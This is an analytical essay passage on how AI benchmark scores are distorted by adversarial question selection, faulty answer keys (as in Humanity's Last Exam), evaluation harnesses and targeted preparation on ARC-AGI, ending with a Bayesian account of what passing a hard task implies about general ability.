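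The problem of weights is also less serious when the differences between systems are large. If one system does better than another on every kind of task, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Finch and Heron swap ranks only because each is better in one environment. The sceptics are right that no score can measure ability over all conceivable tasks without a choice of weights, but a score can still measure ability over a stated range, such as the tasks that people do with a computer.

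Even this more modest aim depends on assumptions that are less likely to hold for AI than for people. Benchmark designers must define the range of tasks and sample from it fairly, which few of those covered by the review did. Developers must also not have prepared a system more for the sampled tasks than for the rest of the range.

The hardest assumption to justify is that success on the tested tasks predicts success on untested ones. A few tests reveal a lot about a person because people have similar brains and grow up in similar surroundings. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't check whether a candidate can tell a lorry from its reflection in a shop window, because nearly everyone who can drive round a town can do that. Legg and Hutter warn in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that tests which work well for people are "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a learning algorithm,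 and note that some of the tasks turned out to be trivial for machines.

Researchers can check this assumption by setting aside whole types of task and predicting how a system will do on them. The ADeLe Team's predictions were fairly accurate in such a trial, but it only tested models that are now old, on questions from existing benchmarks. Developers keep changing how they build and train models, so researchers need to repeat the check for each new kind of system.

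## What happens to a score when tasks are chosen because AI fails them

A test best predicts performance on untried tasks when its questions are a fair sample, but many hard benchmarks are unfair samples by design. Their builders use adversarial selection, keeping tasks because particular AI systems failed them. The ARC Prize Foundation looks for such tasks, while people who want planned coverage think failure is a poor reason to include a task. Selection might sharpen a measurement by removing questions that no longer separate good systems from better ones, but it might also distort the measurement by building the failures of particular systems into the score.

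### Four equally able models

Suppose four models each have a 50% chance of solving any question, independently of the others. A benchmark builder writes 1,000 questions, tests the first three models on them, and discards every question that at least one of the three solves. The chance that all three fail a question is ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, so about 125 questions remain.

The first three models score zero on the finished benchmark because the builder kept only questions they had failed. The builder did not use the fourth model to select questions, so it still has an even chance of answering each one correctly and scores about 50%. Judged by these results alone, it would seem far ahead of the others, although all four are equally good.

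Real models do not fail independently, since they are trained on much the same text and some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose the four models always succeed or fail together on 200 of the 1,000 questions, again with even chances, and are independent on the rest. They fail about 100 of the 200 shared questions, and all of those survive. An eighth of the other 800, or about 100, also survive, and the fourth model solves half of these. It therefore scores about 50 out of 200, or 25%.

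| Questions on which all four succeed or fail together | Questions that survive | Fourth model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 50% |
| 20% | 200 | 25% |
| 50% | 313 | 10% |
| 80% | 425 | 3% |
| 100% | 500 | 0% |

In every row, each of the four models can solve half of the original questions. If their failures are independent, the builder has selected questions that match the particular weaknesses of the first three models. When failures are fully shared, the remaining questions are hard for all four models, so the comparison between them is fair. Even so, a score of zero doesn't reflect the 500 discarded questions that every model solved.

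The example assumes that a model gives the same answer each time. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the first three models would also score about 50% on the finished test, because the builder would have chosen tasks they had failed only by chance.

### How Humanity's Last Exam came about

The best-known exam of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised it because leading models were scoring over 90% on older academic exams.

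Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Each question had to come with a written solution and a short answer that a computer could check, and it had to be original enough that nobody could quickly find the answer online. One question is how many paired tendons a certain bone in a hummingbird supports, and another is to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

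Before an author could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. Exact-answer questions passed if the models could not solve them, and multiple-choice questions passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. When a model got the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. Authors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

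Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times and suggested improvements. About 6,000 candidates remained after this round. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best of these for a public set of 2,500 questions and a private held-out set. Mathematics makes up 41% of the public set.

The first scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, acknowledges that the scores are low partly by design. It says that the models used to screen the questions still scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

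Two models that were not used in the screening show roughly where HLE falls in the table above. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model like o1, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, about the same as o1 on the whole exam. Grok 2 scored in the same low range as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If failures had been close to independent, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 2 should have done much better than the models used in the screening. The screen therefore seems to have found questions that were hard for most models of the time. This evidence is indirect, since DeepSeek-R1 might have done worse than o1 on the discarded questions.

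### Wrong answer keys

Models also fail the same question when its answer key is wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly gets no credit, so the question looks difficult and passes the screen. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the screening models solve 80% of the sound ones. About 190 sound questions survive along with all 50 faulty ones, so screening raises the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

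Human review has to catch these errors, and in HLE it missed many of them. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions against published research. About 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The news site adds that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set.

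The organisers' own audits produced lower figures. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions, and on about 18% in a separate check of biology, chemistry and health. Not every disagreement means the key is wrong, because experts also make mistakes. Scale AI offered a bounty to anyone who reported a serious error, and the organisers later started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising.

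The most thorough revision so far comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted the 2,500 questions into 668 that needed no change, 1,143 that they revised and 689 whose validity they could not settle. The middle figure is not a count of wrong answers, since some revisions changed only the written solution. They then ran recent models on the questions without images, in the original and the revised version:

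| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. After correction, all five models did better on these questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Many of these questions may never have been especially hard and may have passed the screen because they contained a mistake. Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to help check and repair the questions, which may instead have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

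The corrections changed the scores by 8 to 12 points but left these five models in the same order. The errors therefore distorted HLE's measure of how far AI falls short of experts much more than its ranking of models.

Scores on the original exam have risen a great deal. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025, and by August 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* had Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 next with 54.9%. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a flawless candidate would score only about 85%, so these models are about 30 points below the practical maximum rather than 45. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full exam among its legacy tests, and the company's index uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

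### Whether selected sets treat models fairly

HLE's questions were written against one fixed group of models. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced an online platform that repeats the process over several rounds. People write questions that a current model answers as they work, and they try to make it fail. Developers can train a better model on the results, and writers in the next round try to make that model fail. The platform was meant to expose weaknesses that fixed tests had missed, because models that beat people on standard benchmarks were still failing simple examples. Its tasks included question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. *Dynatask* (2022) lists later projects on the platform, including a study of what happens when writers go through many rounds.

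*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes drawbacks of this method. The questions depend on which model the writers faced. They may give too much weight to rare situations, or to the few weaknesses that writers happened to find. Most Dynabench tasks had no human score at the time, which made it hard to tell a weak model from a confusing question. One exception was a set of adversarial questions about images, on which models scored far below people.

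Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the problem directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four existing datasets and 18 language models, and used each model in turn as the adversary, the model used to choose which questions to keep. Two of the datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

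The filter, AFLite, first trains the adversary a little on the task and records how it represents each question internally. Many simple classifiers then predict the answers from these representations. AFLite discards the questions that enough classifiers get right, and repeats this until it removes few more. All 18 models, trained separately on the full task, then answer the remaining questions.

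Filtering with a stronger adversary left questions that were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

The order of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this is probably noise, because a few lucky answers can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. On the common-sense datasets, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But noise does not explain why nearly every model dropped in the ranking, usually by several places, when a copy of it had chosen the questions, while none rose.

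Phang and colleagues also found that the five people who had labelled each question in the sentence datasets agreed less on the questions that stronger adversaries left in. Those questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A comparison between models then depends heavily on the questions whose correct answers are most in doubt, much as it did with HLE.

They found signs of the same unfairness in ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds and scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is weaker because only two of the models they tested had been targets of such human-written sets.

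The size of these effects may not carry over to recent benchmarks, because all the models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the filter is more elaborate than checking whether a chatbot answers correctly. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several different adversaries might spread the unfairness more evenly, but they expect it to do nothing about doubtful answers. HLE fits both expectations. Its organisers screened questions with at least four models, DeepSeek-R1 had no obvious advantage over those models, and the wrong answer keys remained.

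### BIG-bench and its harder versions

Builders can also select whole tasks instead of single questions. BIG-bench is a benchmark of 204 tasks, and Kearns reports that 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed to it. The tasks range from biology and logic puzzles to tests of social bias, and experts provided human scores for comparison.

In 2022, researchers selected 23 BIG-Bench tasks to form BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists all their criteria. For practical reasons, they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human score, or answers that a computer could not easily check. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater.

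This kind of selection depends less on luck than selection based on one attempt at one question. Over 103 questions, lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, so a low score usually reflects a real weakness. But the models trailed the average person on all 23 tasks because the researchers had removed the tasks on which AI was ahead, so this result doesn't show that AI trailed people on BIG-bench as a whole.

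In about three years, tasks that researchers had chosen because models did badly on them became too easy to separate the best models. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models had reached nearly perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks, and built a harder benchmark in response. The researchers who chose the original tasks had correctly identified what was hard for the models of 2022, but this was a poor guide to what would be hard for later models.

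### The case for dropping solved tasks

Defenders of selection argue that a task every leading model solves gives no information about which of them is better. Suppose one model solves 20 of 100 hard questions and another solves 40. If the builder adds 900 questions that both models solve, their scores become 92% and 94%. The second model still has 20 more correct answers, and the evidence that it is better is as strong as before. The extra questions only make the test more expensive to run and make a large difference look small.

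*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) used only the 148 hardest of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, because models scored close to the maximum on the easier ones and differed more on the hard ones.

The argument is sound, but it justifies removing only the questions that every screening model solves, and many builders remove more. In the four-model example, only about 125 of the 875 discarded questions were solved by all three screening models. The other 750 were each solved by one or two of them, and these questions best distinguish the three. Artificial Analysis followed the narrower rule when it cut its physics set, removing only questions that seven leading models had solved in every attempt.

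Builders have a reason to go further because they want a test for models that do not exist yet. A question that all current models fail can't rank them, but it may rank the next generation. HLE did this well. Models' scores hardly differed in early 2025, but later spread over a range of more than 50 points. At its release, though, HLE's scores gave very little information about the models people were using.

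### What a selected set can show

A fixed set of selected tasks can show change over time if the models being compared weren't used to select the tasks. Part of the rise from o1's 8.0% to GPT-5's 25.3% may be due to the questions not having been screened against GPT-5. Screening can't explain the later rise to Claude Fable 5's 55.5% in the same way, because neither it nor GPT-5 was a screening model. Artificial Analysis left out the questions with images, so the 25.3% and 55.5% scores aren't perfectly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. This comparison doesn't establish whether developers had trained on the public questions.

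Selected sets can also show what kinds of mistake models make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that are easy for people, chosen partly because a failure by a leading model would be surprising. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently on groups of four related prompts.

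Across all models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Developers can use this to see where to look for improvements. But the percentage depends on how many of the prompts contain images, and because the prompts were chosen for surprising failures, they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will run into such failures.

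It is much harder to judge how far a model is from general capability when the tasks were chosen because AI fails them. The University of Sydney (2026) accurately described HLE as a collection designed to probe what today's AI cannot do, but a score of 3% on it does not mean that a model is 3% of the way to an expert. The same models scored over 90% on MMLU, an older exam in many academic subjects. Neither score measures how much of human expertise the models had, because HLE's builders had removed questions the models could answer, while MMLU's questions had become easy.

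The comparison with experts is also one-sided. Each HLE question comes from someone who knows its answer, often from years of work on a narrow subject. An expert on hummingbird anatomy would probably fail the question about the Palmyrene inscription. Nobody searched similarly for questions that AI can answer and specialists cannot. If a model wrote 2,500 questions and kept only those that a panel of professors got wrong, the professors would score close to zero on them, but few people would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation avoids part of this problem by checking that ordinary people can do each task, though it still leaves out the tasks that AI has mastered.

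The *Nature* paper on HLE describes the exam as a test of structured academic problems and says that high accuracy would not by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do independent research.

### Unselected questions as a control

The most direct way to measure how much selection distorts a score would be to have the same contributors write some questions that no model screens. Each contributor might write ten questions at the usual level before seeing any model's answers. The organisers would set aside two at random as a control and put the other eight through the normal process. Models that were used for screening and models that were not would then take both sets.

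Suppose a model used to screen the questions and a model not used for screening both solve 60% of the control questions. If they score 8% and 9% on the selected questions, those questions are hard for both models, and the comparison is fair. If they score 8% and 35%, the selected questions mostly reflect weaknesses specific to the first model. In both cases, the control score of 60% is a better estimate of how the models do on the kind of question these experts write.

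Independent experts would also need to check the answer keys in both sets without knowing which set each question came from. A much higher error rate among the selected questions would confirm that the screen concentrates mistakes, and the gap between the two error rates would measure by how much. If the same experts answered questions outside their specialities, the organisers would also have a human baseline.

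HLE's organisers already have the data for a rough version of this test, because they logged the attempted questions that models answered correctly. Those records are an imperfect control, since question writers could see the models' answers and rework a question until the models failed it, and some attempts may be abandoned drafts. A random sample of first drafts, excluding unfinished ones, would be a better control.

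## Whether a high score shows ability or preparation and set-up

When builders keep only the tasks that certain models failed, those models look worse than they are. Targeted preparation, meaning training or engineering aimed at one benchmark or type of task, can make a model look better than it is. The harness can raise or lower a score. Researchers have argued about how preparation and the harness affect scores on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's second set of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, its games without instructions. On both benchmarks, the best scores rose from very low to nearly perfect within two years of release.

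### From below 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

Every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation released the games in March 2026. Kamradt (2026) reported little change in May in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September. The December standings come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the results the foundation announced on the 4th.

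| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Official | Below 1% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Official | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Official | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
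| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |

Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that these scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. Even that comparison may be inexact, because ARC Prize may have changed its harness after July. OpenAI describes the July harness as dropping old messages from view, while ARC Prize says the Standard harness lets a model keep chosen notes for a whole game.

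### Why Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A language model does not remember earlier requests on its own, so before each move the harness has to supply any information about the game so far. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes and decides which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features of the developer's service to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, the service shortens it so that the model can still use its earlier work, a process called compaction.

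Suppose a model discovers on its twelfth move that a certain tile rotates the key it needs. With the Standard harness, it can use this later only if it wrote the discovery down clearly. If it wrote only "tried the tile", it may have to repeat the experiment, and each repetition uses up actions. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning that led to the discovery is still available on the next move.

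ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The results for four of them were:

| Effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

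The two well-known scores used different effort levels. With effort held equal, the gap was 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. More effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. One explanation is that a model with incomplete notes has to work out the game repeatedly, and longer reasoning partly makes up for the missing information. Higher effort also lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer actions and so with fewer requests.

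Constantin reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when ARC Prize turned reasoning off. That would be surprising if preserved reasoning explained the whole gap, because there would have been little reasoning to preserve. Keeping a continuous, well-summarised record of the game may matter at least as much as preserving reasoning.

The scoring rule makes the gap harder to interpret. It squares the ratio of human to model actions, so a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. If that kind of inefficiency explained the gap, Astra would have understood the games almost equally well with both harnesses. But Constantin also reports that Astra solved the game with both harnesses in 167 combinations of game and effort level. The semi-private set has 55 games, and there were at least five effort levels, which makes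 at least 275 combinations. Astra therefore seems to have left many games unfinished with the Standard harness, as well as playing some inefficiently.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, so its official score of 7.8% on simple puzzle games surprised the company. OpenAI's researchers looked at the model's attempts and found two causes of the low score in the official harness.

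The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost its record of early moves.

OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it already used in its own products. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol now solved all six. OpenAI published only the combined effect on the score, so the contribution of each setting is unclear.

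Scores on public games are usually weak evidence of ability because a developer can train on them. That matters less here because OpenAI compared two runs of the same model on the same games, so any earlier training would have been the same in both. OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, Sol scored below the average tester even with the better settings, and a score near 100% is far above ordinary human play.

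### Which set-up measures the model

The foundation chose a minimal harness to test all models under the same conditions and make their weaknesses easy to see. A Provider Adapter depends on software that one company built for its own models. If two models use different adapters, some of the difference in their scores may come from the adapters. Outsiders also can't read the preserved reasoning, so they can't check what information a model kept between moves.

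OpenAI replies that its models learn during training to keep their reasoning, and that customers use them that way. A test that deletes the reasoning measures the models in a set-up that few people would choose. A human player who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes would also learn slowly, and that player's score would not measure normal human learning.

Chollet mostly accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that condition. They give a model no information about the games, so the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is a narrower measure because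 it also depends on how well a model takes notes. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard score in December could reflect better learning, better notes or both.

Constantin goes too far, though, in attributing Astra's result to the harness instead of the model. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored over 98% on hidden games that the foundation had made harder. The improvement from Sol to Astra was therefore larger than the effect of the harness on either model.

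Chollet's rule is harder to apply to a harness that provides a method as well as a memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several outside systems that scored 99% to 100% on the public games in July 2026, when Sol's official result on those games was 13.3%. One of them, Retrodict, logs every frame and requires its model to show that a guess about the rules fits everything seen so far before taking another action. This method would help in almost any investigation, but ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test, in part, whether a system can learn how to investigate, and here a person supplied some of the method. The builders of these systems could also study the games in advance.

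Harnesses made a large difference on ARC-AGI-2 too. ARC Prize (2025) verified a system by Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro improve its solutions over repeated attempts. The system raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, so the method did not depend on one model. ARC Prize still describes such harnesses as specific to their subject, because they need a way to check each attempt. In ARC puzzles, a harness can check whether a proposed rule reproduces the example grids.

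### Goodhart's law and targeted preparation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A school's exam results may be a good sign of how much its pupils know, but if the school spends the year drilling them on past papers, the results will rise by more than their knowledge does.

The same can happen with a puzzle test. Suppose that, across many models, every extra 10 points on grid puzzles goes with an extra 8 points on unfamiliar board games, because both depend on learning new rules. A developer then trains a model on a million computer-generated grid puzzles. Its puzzle score rises by 40 points, which would ordinarily suggest a gain of 32 points on the board games, but the actual gain is 3. The model has become better at puzzles, and nobody has cheated, but its puzzle score is no longer a good guide to its other abilities.

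Developers have had strong reasons to prepare for ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all published ARC-AGI results with their models in 2025. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won that year's competition, relied heavily on computer-generated puzzles and scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. The rules allowed this and rewarded the best score on new puzzles of a known type.

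The ARC Prize Foundation also found signs that a commercial model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, was already familiar with ARC. The foundation's software sends each puzzle as rows of digits without mentioning ARC or any colours. While solving one, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those digits. The foundation concluded that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. It believes such familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but it could not tell how much, or whether developers had arranged it on purpose.

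This evidence shows that Gemini recognised the format, but not that it had been trained on the hidden puzzles. It could have learned the colour code from the many websites and programs about ARC, and knowing that 3 means green would not reveal the rule in a new puzzle. Familiarity with the format still weakens the claim that the puzzles are new to Gemini, because Gemini may also have learned the kinds of rule that ARC puzzles tend to use.

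### What private sets prevent

Chollet and colleagues consider the fully private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles free from leaks in theory, but see some risk that the semi-private ones could leak. Even if a set never leaks, developers can still prepare their systems with similar puzzles.

That weakness follows from the benchmark's design. The public training puzzles are meant to introduce all the basic concepts a test-taker will need. A person might look at a few of them before starting, but a developer can use them to generate millions of new combinations, some of which may closely resemble the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize calls this a new type of overfitting. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned its training examples too closely to handle new ones, but here the model can handle new puzzles if they are similar enough to the old ones.

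For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the hidden games different from the public ones. It does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, because developers can tune their systems on those games. One contestant's experience suggests that the precaution works. Among the best entries up to the end of June, the third-placed entrant found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard (ARC Prize, 2026). A developer with enough money could still invent thousands of small games and train a model to explore them. The hidden games would then test how well that training carries over to other games of the same general type.

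### Small systems built for the puzzles

If a system that can only solve grid puzzles scores well on ARC-AGI, a high score does not require general ability. Researchers have built several such systems. The best-known is the Tiny Recursive Model of 2025, which has 7 million parameters, compared with billions in even a modest language model. It guesses an answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. CompressARC, from the same year, has only 76,000 parameters and starts with no training. It learns each puzzle separately by looking for the shortest description that accounts for the grids, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card.

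Others have used very little computing power. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and takes 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Faisal mentions that a team in the 2026 competition trained a 76-million-parameter network from scratch.

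| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | Not reported | 13.33% |
| 76-million-parameter network | Not reported | 35.69% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles (AlexNot's is for public ones), so small differences between them mean little. But the last figure suggests that a specialised network can solve more than a third of ARC-AGI-2 without knowledge of language or the wider world. For comparison, the best verified score of any commercial model in December 2025 was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5.

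Opus may still have used general abilities to solve the puzzles. A pocket calculator can multiply without understanding anything, but a person who multiplies in their head may be using abilities that also help with other problems. The small systems show that a system with no general ability can score about 36%, so we can't tell from the score alone whether a system has general ability. The small systems also took a lot of human ingenuity to design, so on Chollet's definition of intelligence, much of the credit for their skill belongs to the people who built them.

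### The 2026 competition winners

In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the Grand Prize. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. All the winning systems run offline, and anyone may use their code. A year earlier, ARC Prize had judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85%, but that reaching it efficiently would require new scientific ideas. On that view, the winning scores largely reflect better engineering.

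Purpose-built systems can also be large. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. Frieder compressed the model to fit the competition's hardware, and credits the result to a combination of many choices, with no single component being decisive. The system is specialised for the competition, but it starts from a model with broad training in language and code.

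Success in the games depended even more clearly on general models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Its leading entry in June used an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played each game by writing and running short programs. The team found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, while a better underlying model improved its play. The third-placed entrant in June had built extra components for choosing between possible actions, but scored best with all of them switched off.

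Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the games. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs. Frieder did not train it on the test games, so it had to work out their rules during play. But one of the submissions chosen for each competition used a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. So some preparation for the task had gone into the model as well as the harness.

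So far, there is much stronger evidence that narrow systems can score well on the puzzles than on the games. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore better evidence of general ability than high scores on ARC-AGI-2. This could change, since the games are less than a year old and inexpensive specialised systems took several years to do well on ARC-AGI-1.

### What would settle the point

The clearest evidence would come from a new type of task, with all the leading models tested on the day of its release. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close to this. The best verified system had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025, yet in March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Skill at grid puzzles may have carried over poorly to other kinds of learning. Some of the failure may also have been due to the set-up, because OpenAI's later test showed that the official harness could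 greatly lower a model's score.

A better release-day test would use two harnesses that the organisers and developers had fixed beforehand, a minimal one for all models and each developer's normal product settings. If a model did well with its normal settings on tasks that nobody outside the organisation had seen, neither practice on that type of task nor a harness built for it could explain the result.

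For existing benchmarks, developers would need to disclose whether a model had trained on the public tasks, on generated tasks like them, or in similar games. They could show more by training two versions of a model in the same way, except that only one received such material. If the prepared version scored 95% and the other 90%, preparation would matter little, but if the other scored 30%, the high score would mostly reflect practice. The foundation never had this comparison for o3, which OpenAI had trained on public ARC puzzles. Repeating the full training of a large model would be expensive, but a developer could repeat only the last stages without the material, or use a smaller model.

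Testers can also check whether a model depends on a familiar format without help from developers. They could replace the digits in an ARC grid with unfamiliar symbols, so that the model could not use the colour code it had learned. A sharp fall in the score would show that the model depended on the usual format. A steady score would rule out that dependence, but the model could still have practised the underlying rules.

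Commercial games also offer some evidence. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model could still have learned a great deal from discussions of the original *Slay the Spire*. A new type of task would avoid this problem. The foundation's next chance to provide one is ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

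## How much passing one hard task should change a broad judgement

Suppose a model passes a hard task that its developer did not prepare it for, with a harness that nobody disputes. How much this should raise an observer's confidence that the model has general ability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a general system would pass the task divided by the probability that a narrow one would.

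### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general and the other 900 are narrow, so a randomly chosen system has a 10% chance of being general. General systems pass a certain task 80% of the time and narrow ones 5% of the time, so a general system is 16 times as likely to pass (a likelihood ratio of 16). On average, 80 general systems and 45 narrow ones pass. Since 80 of these 125 are general, a pass raises the chance that a system is general from 10% to 64%. If narrow systems passed half the time, 450 of them would pass along with the 80 general ones, and a pass would raise the chance only to 15%.

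The table adds two other kinds of task and shows what a failure would mean. The starting chance is 10% in every row.

| Kind of task | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance of generality after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for narrow systems | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| Open to narrow methods | 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| Easy for any general system | 99% | 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
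| Nearly impossible for both | 2% | 1% | 18% | 10% |
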